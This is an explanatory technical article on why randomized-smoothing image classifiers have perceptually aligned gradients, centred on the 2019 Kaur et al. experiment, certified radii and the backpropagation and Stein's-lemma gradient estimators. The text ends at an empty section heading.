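# Perceptually aligned gradients of randomized-smoothing classifiers

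## Smoothed classifiers, input gradients and perceptual alignment

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and averages the results. A classifier's input gradient gives, for every pixel, the change that would raise the score of a class. The gradient is perceptually aligned if those changes look to a person like parts of that class, such as a beak or a patch of fur, rather than static. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) reported in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that smoothed classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients. Until then, researchers had seen them mostly in networks made robust by a quite different method, training on adversarial examples.

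### Classifiers and their input gradients

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural-network classifier f turns such a list x into k probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. Its layers compute a raw score z_c(x) for each class c, the logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

f_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)).

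The network's decision is the class with the highest probability.

The input gradient is the derivative of a class's score with respect to the pixels. It has one entry for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. A large positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the score. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image varies.

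"Score" can mean the logit or the probability, and the choice matters more than it seems to. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇f_c = f_c · (∇z_c − Σ_j f_j ∇z_j),

so the gradient of the probability also contains the logit gradients of all the rival classes, and it shrinks to almost nothing once the network is nearly certain, whether for class c or against it. The logit gradient ∇z_c has neither trait. Some authors work with the gradient of the loss −log f_y(x) for the correct class y, which points exactly opposite to the gradient of that class's probability.

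### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image x + δ that a network misclassifies although the perturbation δ is too small to mislead a person. "Small" means that some norm of δ is at most a bound ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, the usual bound lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255. Work on smoothing mostly uses the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the Euclidean length of δ. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

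Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a perturbation. It repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss, moving the image back into the ball of radius ε around the starting image whenever a step takes it outside. In the targeted version, each step raises the score of a class the attacker has picked.

Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the min-max problem min_θ E[max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x+δ, y)], where θ is the weights, L is the loss and S is the set of allowed perturbations.

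### Averaging over noise

Adversarial training comes without proof. A network that withstands every known attack may fall to the next one. Randomized smoothing gives up some accuracy for a guarantee. It starts from an ordinary network f, the base network, and replaces it with its average over Gaussian noise:

f̂_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

From here on, ε is a noise vector whose entries, one per pixel value, are drawn independently with standard deviation σ. (The literature also uses ε for the attack bound.) The smoothed classifier is f̂_σ, and σ is its noise level.

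The definition has two forms. In soft smoothing, f returns its softmax probabilities, which are averaged over the noisy copies. In hard smoothing, f returns only its decision, as a vector with a 1 for the winning class and 0 elsewhere, so the average is the share of noisy copies that vote for each class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, write both as one formula with a different final step after the logits. The two averages can differ a good deal. If the base network gives "terrier" a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, the soft average is 0.6 and the hard average is 1.

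Researchers have mostly used the hard form for certification. They prefer the soft form for work on gradients, because a classifier's decision stays constant under tiny changes to the image, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked the soft classifier and found that this also produced good adversarial examples for the hard one.

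### Monte Carlo prediction and the certified radius

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly when f is a deep network, so it is estimated by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the procedure for hard smoothing that most later work follows. The classifier runs n noisy copies of the image through the base network and counts the votes. It returns the leading class if that class beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper's classifier with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000, at a permitted error rate of 0.1%.

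The guarantee is a radius. Let p_A be the probability that the base network returns the leading class on a noisy copy, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier's decision stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.64, and R = 0.25 × 2.93, or about 0.73. Kaur and colleagues state the same formula for soft smoothing, with averaged probabilities in place of vote shares. It follows from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a Gaussian average can change.

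Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or a thousand pixels by 8. The noise is far larger. At σ = 0.5, a noise vector for a 224-by-224 color image has a length of about σ√150,528, or 194. The base network therefore receives images very different from one that a person would call slightly altered, and this affects training.

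The true p_A is unknown, so certification uses a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues guess the leading class from 100 noisy copies, estimate its probability from 100,000 fresh ones, and set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This simplified formula certifies nothing when p_A is at or below one half, although Delattre and colleagues note that the two-class formula can still give a positive radius there. The number of samples also limits the radius. With about 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius at 99.9% confidence is roughly 4σ, even if the classifier assigns every copy to the same class.

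A higher σ allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of clean images correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified to radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00, it classified 44% of clean images correctly, and 12% were both classified correctly and certified to radius 3.0.

### Two procedures under the name "randomized smoothing"

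The radius formula holds for any base network, but the radius is only useful if the network classifies noisy images well. An ordinary network is not trained on noisy images, whose distribution at moderate σ hardly overlaps with that of natural images. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on images with added Gaussian noise, at the same σ that they use for averaging. A typical smoothed classifier thus combines noise training with averaging at prediction time, though either can be used without the other.

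The literature uses "randomized smoothing" for both averaging a classifier's predictions over noise and training it on noisy inputs, sometimes within one paper. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) review earlier work and describe the technique as local averaging with normal noise. But in their own experiments, "Randomized Smoothing" is the training loss E[ℓ(f(x+ε), y)], where ℓ is the cross-entropy −log f_y. This loss trains the network on noisy inputs without averaging its predictions.

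The two expressions differ in where the expectation is taken. Noise training minimises E[−log f_y(x+ε)], the average loss of the base network on noisy copies. The loss of the smoothed classifier is −log E[f_y(x+ε)], the loss of the average prediction. Since −log is convex, the first is never smaller than the second, so noise training minimises an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's loss, but the two losses have different gradients with respect to the image. Salman and colleagues found that this difference matters for attacks. Raising the average loss amounts to looking for an adversarial example of the base network that survives noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective against the smoothed classifier. A result about "randomized smoothing" and gradients can therefore be hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters trained the network on noisy images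 or averaged its predictions over noise.

### Three observations called perceptual alignment

"Perceptually aligned gradients" is no tidier as a term. Srinivas and colleagues count three observations that go by it.

Perceptual alignment can mean that the gradient at a given image highlights what a person would consider relevant. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradient for standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. They clipped and rescaled the gradients for display but did not otherwise process them. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise.

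Following a perceptually aligned gradient also generates features of a class. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with a much larger bound than they had used in training, so that the image could change visibly. This produced a noisy version of the original on a standard network, but on an adversarially trained one it produced an image that people could often take for a member of another class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They drew a blurry seed image from a Gaussian fitted to the images of a class, then ran targeted PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 until the class appeared.

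Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet samples reached an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. This score overstates the quality of the samples, because it is higher for images that a separate classifier labels with confidence. Santurkar and colleagues note that their samples are in essence adversarial examples, which tend to transfer from one network to another. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and where lower is better, they scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. The images did contain recognisable class features, which is enough to support the claim about gradients.

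By contrast, a standard network can give a high class score to a wide range of images, almost none of which a person would recognize as that class. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class's log probability upward until a CIFAR-10 network was 90% confident. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of one class, by the same measure, vary along about 10.

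In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain a network's decisions more clearly and were not studying robustness. They added noise to copies of a photograph, computed the gradient of an ordinary Inception network's class score at each copy, and averaged the resulting maps. The averages looked sharper and more coherent than the raw gradient. They looked best when the noise level was 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 copies. The researchers conjectured that the derivative fluctuates wildly between images that no person could tell apart, so a local average is more meaningful than the value at any one point. Up to sampling error, such a map is the input gradient of the averaged class score, so it shows the gradient of a smoothed network without any noise training.

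The three need not go together. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues displayed the absolute value of the gradient because it made clearer pictures. The absolute value discards the sign, which is needed to follow the gradient. A map could trace the outline of a dog well even if the signed steps added up to static. A map also describes a single image, whereas changing an image to show a new class takes many gradients in a row, most of them computed at images that are no longer photographs.

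Papers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" differently. Kaur and colleagues use it to mean the generation of class content. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, define it by how the gradient itself looks, but test for it by running a large targeted attack and inspecting the result. They call it a qualitative trait and add that countless directions could make an image look more like a given class, so there is no single right gradient to compare with. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still uses the loose term, citing perceptually aligned gradients as a reason for building on adversarially trained networks.

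### Adversarial training or robustness in general?

The early results were consistent with two explanations, and Tsipras and colleagues offered a version of each. The first is that robustness itself produces perceptually aligned gradients. A network that ignores perturbations too small for people to notice shares an invariance with human vision, so any change that affects its output should be visible to people too. This should hold for any robust classifier. The second is that the alignment comes from adversarial training. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem, as do generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that this shared structure might be why both give smooth transitions from one class to another. If the training procedure is responsible, a classifier made robust by other means might not have perceptually aligned gradients.

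There was already some evidence that the effect did not depend on adversarial training. As Tsipras and colleagues mention, Ross and Doshi-Velez had penalised the size of the input gradient during training and obtained more human-aligned gradients, along with targeted adversarial examples that resembled the target class. But their examples were digits and other characters, not photographs. A smoothed classifier whose base network is trained on images with only random noise added is a better test, because it is provably robust within its certified radius, works on ImageNet, and is trained without searching for worst-case perturbations. Kaur and colleagues used this kind of classifier in 2019.

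## The 2019 experiment: repainting images with a smoothed network's gradient

Kaur and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph to raise a network's score for a different class. On an ordinary network this only adds grain, so researchers studying what a class score responds to had added regularisers, terms that penalise unnatural images, to the search. Santurkar and colleagues found that regularisers are unnecessary with an adversarially trained network. Kaur and colleagues ran the same unregularised search on a smoothed network, so any fur or feathers that appeared had to come from the network's gradient.

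### The search and its scale

The base network was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, which Cohen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. Kaur and colleagues also averaged over noise of this σ whenever they computed a gradient, so their smoothed network combines noise training with averaging. For a photograph x₀ and a target class t, they looked for the image

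x* = arg max E[z_t(x + ε)] subject to ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40,

where z_t is the base network's logit for class t and ε is the noise.

The search took 300 steps of PGD. Each step made 20 copies of the current image, each with different random noise, and averaged the input gradients of the target logit at those copies. It then moved the image along the average gradient with a step size of 0.7, projecting it back into the ball if it had left. The noise was used only to estimate the gradient, so the finished image contained no added noise. Each image required 6,000 gradient computations, compared with 300 without averaging.

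Kaur and colleagues call the method projected steepest descent. In the ℓ2 norm, this normally means that every step has the same length, regardless of the gradient's size. An image that moved in a straight line would then reach the edge of the ball after 58 steps, leaving about 240 steps to redistribute the change among its pixels.

A change of length 40 is easy to see. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, it shifts each value by 40/√150,528, or about 0.10, which is 26 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Concentrated in a patch of 23 by 23 pixels, it could turn the patch from black to white. It is about twenty times the largest radius certifiable at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples. Kaur and colleagues call the results "large-ε targeted adversarial examples", but assigning such an image to the target class is not a failure of the smoothed classifier, because the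 certificate never covered changes of this size and a person may well agree with the new label.

The noise is larger still. A single noise vector has a length of about 194, almost five times the whole budget of 40. But the noise is spread over every direction, and its standard deviation along any one fixed direction is only 0.5. A shift of 40 along the line from the original photograph to the repainted one is therefore 80 standard deviations. A network that responds to the right pattern can detect such a change even though it is much shorter than the noise.

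### Three networks compared

Kaur and colleagues compared the smoothed network with an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, trained on neither noise nor adversarial examples. All three searches ran for 300 steps with a budget of 40. Images from the smoothed and adversarially trained networks took on coherent features of the target class, but those from the ordinary network did not.

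Kaur and colleagues used a step size of 2.8 for the ordinary network but 0.7 for the other two, and they give no reason for the difference. A step four times as long could make an image rougher, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because Tsipras and colleagues had already obtained noisy images from standard networks.

Kaur and colleagues chose both the photographs and the target classes at random for their larger grids of pictures from the smoothed network. Because the study's evidence is pictures, a careful choice of starting images could make the method look much better than it is. For example, a photograph of a brown animal on grass already resembles photographs of many other brown animals on grass. In many random pairs, the photograph doesn't resemble the target class in this way.

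The paper also used the same objective to grow images of a class from blurry random seeds.

### More noise, more coherent objects

Kaur and colleagues repeated the search at noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, again with a budget of 40. At low σ, PGD tended to scatter features of the target class across the picture, while at high σ it tended to produce a single, coherent instance of the class.

Accuracy on clean images fell as σ increased, from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0, in figures that Salman and colleagues reproduce. The σ = 1.0 network, which produced the most coherent objects, was the least accurate of the three. The better images therefore cannot come simply from better recognition of the classes, at least as measured by test accuracy.

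One plausible reason is that heavy noise hides small details, so a network trained on it has to rely on large shapes. Kaur and colleagues did not test this, and their comparison could not have settled it, because Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 presumably changed both the noise in the training images and the noise in the averaging.

### The number of noisy copies

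The number N of noisy copies per step made much less difference. Kaur and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 and 75, and saw no large difference between 20 copies and any higher number. With a single copy, the images looked slightly less developed. For example, a terrier had fewer ears at N = 1 than at larger N. Since one copy was almost enough, it is unclear how much the averaging contributes.

Attacks that only aim to cause a mistake depend far more on the number of noisy copies. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and a small perturbation budget. With one noisy copy per step, their attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. It became stronger as they added copies, with little further improvement beyond about 128. A search with 300 steps and a budget of 40 can tolerate many badly aimed steps, whereas an attack with a small budget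 cannot, so the search can work with a rough gradient even if that gradient is inaccurate.

### The choice of score

Santurkar and colleagues had minimised the cross-entropy loss in their experiments on adversarially trained networks. The counterpart for a smoothed classifier is −log E[f_t(x + ε)], the negative logarithm of the averaged probability. Kaur and colleagues tried this loss but judged that its images resembled the target class less than those from the averaged logit, which they used for the rest of the paper.

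The certificate applies to averaged probabilities or votes, but the gradient of an averaged logit, which is a different function of the image, produced the best pictures. The gradient of the averaged probability, which is the literal meaning of "the gradient of the smoothed classifier", produces less convincing ones.

It is unclear why the logit did better, because Kaur and colleagues did not separate the possible causes. The cross-entropy search used a step size of 2.0 instead of 0.7, and its gradient estimate is biased, while the averaged logit's is not. The way the cross-entropy gradient combines the noisy copies may also be a problem. It weights each copy by the probability that the base network already gives the target class. Early in the search these probabilities are tiny and can differ by orders of magnitude, so one or two of the 20 copies could determine the direction of the step.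 The averaged logit weights all the copies equally.

### Better certificates without better pictures

Salman and colleagues had proposed a different way to train the base network, called SmoothAdv. It searches for adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier, adds Gaussian noise to them, and trains the base network on the result. This improves the certificates. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, training with noise alone gave a smoothed classifier that was correct and certifiably robust at radius 1.0 on 37% of test images. SmoothAdv raised this to as much as 43%. At radius 1.5, the figure rose from 29% to as much as 37%.

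Kaur and colleagues compared images produced with the noise-trained network and with the more robust, adversarially trained one at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, and found no large difference in visual quality. If robustness produces perceptually aligned gradients, the more robust network might be expected to produce better images. They kept the noise-trained network for their main experiments to show that the effect arises without any adversarial training.

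Raising σ extends the radius that a classifier can certify, and it also changed the pictures. SmoothAdv improved certified accuracy at a fixed σ but did not visibly change them. This suggests, only tentatively, that the pictures depend on the noise level and not on certified robustness as such. The gain from SmoothAdv is moderate, and a similar gain in picture quality would be easy to miss by eye.

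### What pictures can establish

Kaur and colleagues judged the images only by eye. They did not ask other people to rate them or compute a numerical measure. This is not a serious weakness for the main finding, because readers can see in the printed figures that the ordinary network's images look like noise and the smoothed network's do not. The finer comparisons are much less secure, because "no large difference" between SmoothAdv and noise training, or between 20 copies and 75, is a judgment about a few dozen pictures by people who knew which was which.

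Later work on other networks shows what a human test could look like. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues changed white noise until its activations at one layer of a network matched those of a natural image. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They did hardly better than chance on images matched at the last layers of ordinary networks, although the networks classified these images the same way as the originals. Some changes to training or architecture made the images more recognisable without making the network more robust. The same 16-way test on repainted photographs would give a recognition rate for every σ, every N and both losses.

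*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) comes closer to the 2019 question. The researchers used adversarially trained ("robustified") artificial neural networks (ANNs) to find small changes to photographs, then tested how people categorised the altered images. The changes strongly disrupted people's judgments or pushed them towards a chosen category, although researchers had presumed human vision to be insensitive to changes of that size. There is no comparable behavioural evidence for smoothed networks.

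Recognisable features also do not show that a network draws its category boundaries where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They searched BigGAN's inputs to generate 1,008 images that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, and asked 60 participants to choose between the two classes. On the images it was used to make, each classifier predicted the participants' choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

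The first of these figures is weak evidence against the classifiers, because the average over the four has to be about 50%. The two classifiers disagree on every image, so exactly one of them matches any given participant. The experiment does show that none of the four matched participants clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, though the researchers had selected these images to be contentious. Reznik and colleagues point out that changes made with a robust network can affect people even if the network and people share only part of what they respond to. A smoothed network that paints a convincing terrier may likewise share only part of what people respond to.

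### Is it a general property of robust classifiers?

Kaur and colleagues phrase their title as a question and claim only that their finding supports the hypothesis that perceptually aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers. That claim is about as strong as the evidence allows. Their experiment extended the finding from adversarial training to randomized smoothing, but two methods are a small sample of the ways to make a classifier robust, and the experiment covered one architecture and one dataset.

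The two methods also overlap, because both train the network to label perturbed images correctly. Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation, while noise training draws one at random. The 2019 result shows that this search is not necessary to produce the pictures, but training on perturbed images could still produce both the robustness and the pictures without one causing the other. A stronger test would use a classifier that is robust for another reason, such as an architecture that limits how fast its output can change.

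### Few later reports, and no direct replication

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the targeted-image experiment on smoothed ImageNet networks. Later papers mostly cite the result, develop theory about it or study related networks.

Srinivas and colleagues made the closest measurement. They trained ResNet-18 networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images and compared the networks' input gradients with those of a generative model. As the noise level increased, the similarity rose and then fell. This result supports the link between noise training and alignment, using numbers and repeated training runs, which the 2019 study lacked. It also suggests that more noise is not always better. But these networks did not average over noise at prediction time, the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the comparison used the gradient at a given image, not the image after 300 gradient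 steps. For full-size ImageNet photographs, Srinivas and colleagues used only adversarially trained networks.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) proves a theorem about averaging over noise in one-layer networks. The theorem compares the smoothed network's input gradient at an image with its gradient at the nearest adversarial example. If the gradient does not become too small between those two points, the difference between the two gradients has an upper bound proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. The gradient at the image therefore points roughly at right angles to the nearest decision boundary. This makes it a more faithful guide to the classifier, but it can still look like random noise.

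*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) analyzes how the loss in noise training changes with the noise level and derives a term that aligns gradients. It cites Kaur and colleagues for an "empirical report" that fits this. The derivation gives a reason to expect the 2019 result, but the paper relies on that result for its evidence about smoothing and does not report a second observation of it.

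More recent evidence comes from diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it step by step. A classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a class, but the classifier then has to work on noisy images, as the base network did in 2019. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that classifiers not trained on such noise lose accuracy on these images and give unstable, uninformative gradients. Applying the classifier to an estimate of the noise-free image made the gradients much steadier, though less steady than those of a robust classifier. This fits the view that the base network's training matters for the 2019 result, although the 2025 study did not average gradients over many noisy copies of one image.

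People who want perceptually aligned gradients for practical use have often turned to adversarial training instead of randomized smoothing. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers its image generation with a classifier trained on PGD examples, and cites Tsipras and colleagues for the alignment. Its reason for preferring such classifiers is that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients almost arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or loss. Adversarial training removes much of this freedom because its loss depends on attacks that follow the gradient. Noise training does not control the gradient directly, since its loss involves only the network's outputs on noisy images. Yet the smoothed network of 2019 did not produce static, which suggests that alignment does not require direct control of the gradient during training.

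## Estimating the gradient: backpropagation through noise and Stein's lemma

The input gradient of a smoothed network cannot be computed exactly. The smoothed score is an integral over all possible noise vectors, each of which has 150,528 entries for a 224-by-224 colour image. A deep network is too irregular for anyone to solve this integral by hand, and a grid with only two points per pixel value would require 2^150,528 evaluations. Researchers therefore estimate the gradient from random noise vectors, just as they estimate the prediction. They can average the gradients that backpropagation computes at noisy copies of the image, or they can use Stein's lemma, which needs only the network's outputs. Both methods estimate the same gradient, but on a photograph they need very different numbers of samples.

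Let f(x) be the base network's score for one class, which can be a logit, a softmax probability or, in hard smoothing, a vote of 1 or 0. Let d be the number of pixel values. Smoothing here means averaging f over noise at prediction time. The derivations hold for any base network, whether or not it was trained on noisy images.

### Averaging backpropagated gradients

The slope of f̂_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] along a direction u is the limit of

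E[(f(x + δu + ε) − f(x + ε)) / δ]

as the step δ shrinks to zero. If the limit can move inside the expectation, the quotient for each noise vector becomes the base network's own slope at that noisy copy, and

∇f̂_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

By the dominated convergence theorem, the limit can move inside the expectation if one bound covers all the difference quotients. A Lipschitz function has such a bound, because its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The logits of a ResNet-50 are Lipschitz because the network is built from linear and piecewise linear layers, which makes the logits continuous with finite, though possibly steep, slopes. The gradient doesn't exist where two linear pieces meet, but the probability that random noise moves the input to such a point is zero.

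The backpropagation estimator replaces the expectation with an average over N noise vectors:

∇f̂_σ(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i).

The backpropagation estimator is unbiased, so its mean over repeated draws is the true gradient for any number of noise samples N, including N = 1. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls this type of estimator "pathwise". SmoothGrad computes the same average.

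Kaur and colleagues made the images of the 2019 experiment with this estimator, not with Stein's formula.

### Stein's lemma: moving the derivative onto the noise

The other estimator never differentiates the network. To derive it, write the expectation as an integral over the Gaussian density φ_σ:

f̂_σ(x) = ∫ f(x + ε) φ_σ(ε) dε, with φ_σ(ε) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖ε‖²/2σ²).

Now substitute u = x + ε, so that u is the noisy image itself:

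f̂_σ(x) = ∫ f(u) φ_σ(u − x) du.

The original image x now appears only in the density. Changing x moves the cloud of noise across a fixed landscape of network outputs, so only the density needs a derivative, and that derivative is simple:

∇_x φ_σ(u − x) = ((u − x)/σ²) φ_σ(u − x).

*Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026), which uses this kind of smoothing for optimisation, justifies differentiating under the integral by dominated convergence. Putting the derivative into the integral and changing back from u to ε gives

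∇f̂_σ(x) = (1/σ²) E[ε f(x + ε)].

By Stein's lemma, this expression equals E[∇f(x + ε)] when f is smooth enough for both to be defined. The Stein estimator draws N noise vectors, multiplies each by the network's output at x plus that vector, averages the products and divides by σ².

Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) give the same proof for other noise distributions in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*. For a noise density μ, the weight on each output is −∇log μ(ε), which is ε/σ² for Gaussian noise of variance σ². (The paper's remark on this case gives ε/σ, which would be right for unit-variance noise that is multiplied by σ before it is added.) This method is also known as the score-function estimator because statisticians call the derivative of a log density a score. Here, the score is that of the noise density, not a class score or the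 score of the data.

Because ε has mean zero, E[ε f(x + ε)] is the covariance between the noise and the output. Dividing it by the variance of the noise gives the slope of a linear regression of the output on the noise. The smoothed gradient is therefore the slope of the linear function that best fits the base network's outputs over the noisy copies. If copies that are brighter at one pixel tend to score higher for "terrier", the gradient for that class is positive at that pixel.

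The derivation holds for any bounded f, such as a vote or a probability, even if f is discontinuous. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that Gaussian averaging makes even a hard classifier infinitely differentiable, with a Taylor series that converges everywhere.

### A step function on which backpropagation fails

A one-dimensional example shows how the two estimators can disagree. Let f(x) = 1 for x > 0 and 0 otherwise, which is a hard classifier with its boundary at zero. The smoothed version is the probability that x + ε is positive:

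f̂_σ(x) = Φ(x/σ).

At x = 0, its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.798 for σ = 0.5. Stein's formula gives the same value. Only positive noise values contribute to the expectation E[ε · 1{ε > 0}] = σ/√(2π) = 0.1995, and dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives 0.798.

Backpropagation returns zero because the step is flat on both sides of the boundary. Its derivative is zero at every sampled point, and so is any average of these derivatives. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the estimates also have zero variance, so checking whether the samples agree would not reveal the error. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that when the function has jumps, the average of sampled gradients almost surely fails to converge to the smoothed gradient, even as the number of samples grows.

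The error comes from moving the limit inside the expectation. For a small step δ, the quotient is 1/δ on an interval of width δ and zero elsewhere. Its integral stays finite as δ shrinks, but the interval shrinks to a single point, which random samples never hit. The quotients have no common bound, so the dominated convergence theorem doesn't apply.

A steep but continuous function causes nearly as much trouble. Suppose f rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a ramp of width 0.001 centred on zero. Backpropagation is now unbiased, but with σ = 0.5 only about one noise value in 1,250 lands on the ramp. An average over 20 copies is exactly zero about 98% of the time, and when a single copy lands on the ramp, the average is 50 instead of the correct 0.8. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias" because the estimator is correct on average but looks biased in any sample of realistic size. Levine,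 Kumar and colleagues (2020) use a similar near-step in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* and conclude that a reliable estimate needs a number of samples at least proportional to the base network's largest possible gradient. For an unrestricted deep network, the known upper bounds on that gradient are typically very large.

Image classifiers can come close to such a ramp, because a softmax probability can make most of its change from 0 to 1 in a thin region between classes. Logits keep their slope outside that region, so every noisy copy can contribute a useful gradient. This may be one reason the averaged logit produced better pictures than the averaged probability in 2019, although nobody appears to have tested it.

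Backpropagation gives no useful gradient for hard smoothing, where the votes are constant almost everywhere, and it can't be used when an experimenter sees only a network's outputs. Stein's estimator applies directly in both cases. An experimenter with the network's weights can also replace the votes with softmax probabilities and backpropagate, as Salman and colleagues did for their main attack, but this gives the gradient of a different smoothed function.

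### Why the logarithm causes bias

Attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss −log f̂_σ(x), where f is now the probability of the class in question. By the chain rule, this gradient is −∇f̂_σ(x)/f̂_σ(x). The plug-in estimator replaces the top and the bottom of this fraction with averages over the same N noisy copies:

−Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i) / Σ_i f(x + ε_i).

The ratio of the two averages is biased even though each average is unbiased, because the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means. Suppose the base network gives the class a probability of 0.9 on half of the noisy copies, where its gradient is a, and 0.1 on the other half, where its gradient is b. The smoothed probability is 0.5, and the true gradient of the loss is −(a + b). With one copy per estimate, the plug-in value is −a/0.9 half of the time and −b/0.1 the other half, so its mean is about −(0.56a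 + 5b). This gives the low-probability copies nine times too much weight relative to the others. With 20 copies per estimate, the mean is about −(0.99a + 1.08b).

The one-copy estimate is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss E[−log f(x + ε)], which noise training minimises. As N grows, the mean of the plug-in estimator moves from this gradient towards the gradient of the smoothed classifier's loss.

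For large N, the expected plug-in loss exceeds the true loss by roughly Var[f(x + ε)] / (2N f̂_σ(x)²). This bias shrinks as 1/N, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√N. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use a classical inequality to show that the variance is at most σ² times the mean squared length of the base network's gradient under noise. The bias is therefore small for a network that changes slowly under noise, but it can be large at the start of a targeted search, when the probability of the target class, which is squared in the denominator, is tiny.

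Kaur and colleagues knew of no unbiased estimator for this loss, and used the biased plug-in estimator when they tried it. For a given set of noise vectors, the logarithm contributes only the denominator, a positive number that changes the estimate's length but not its direction. If every PGD step has the same length, PGD takes the same steps with the plug-in estimator as with a plain average of the probability gradients. In that case, the logarithm's bias cannot explain why the cross-entropy images of 2019 looked worse than the logit images, though the difference between averaging probabilities and averaging logits still could.

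### The cost of using outputs alone

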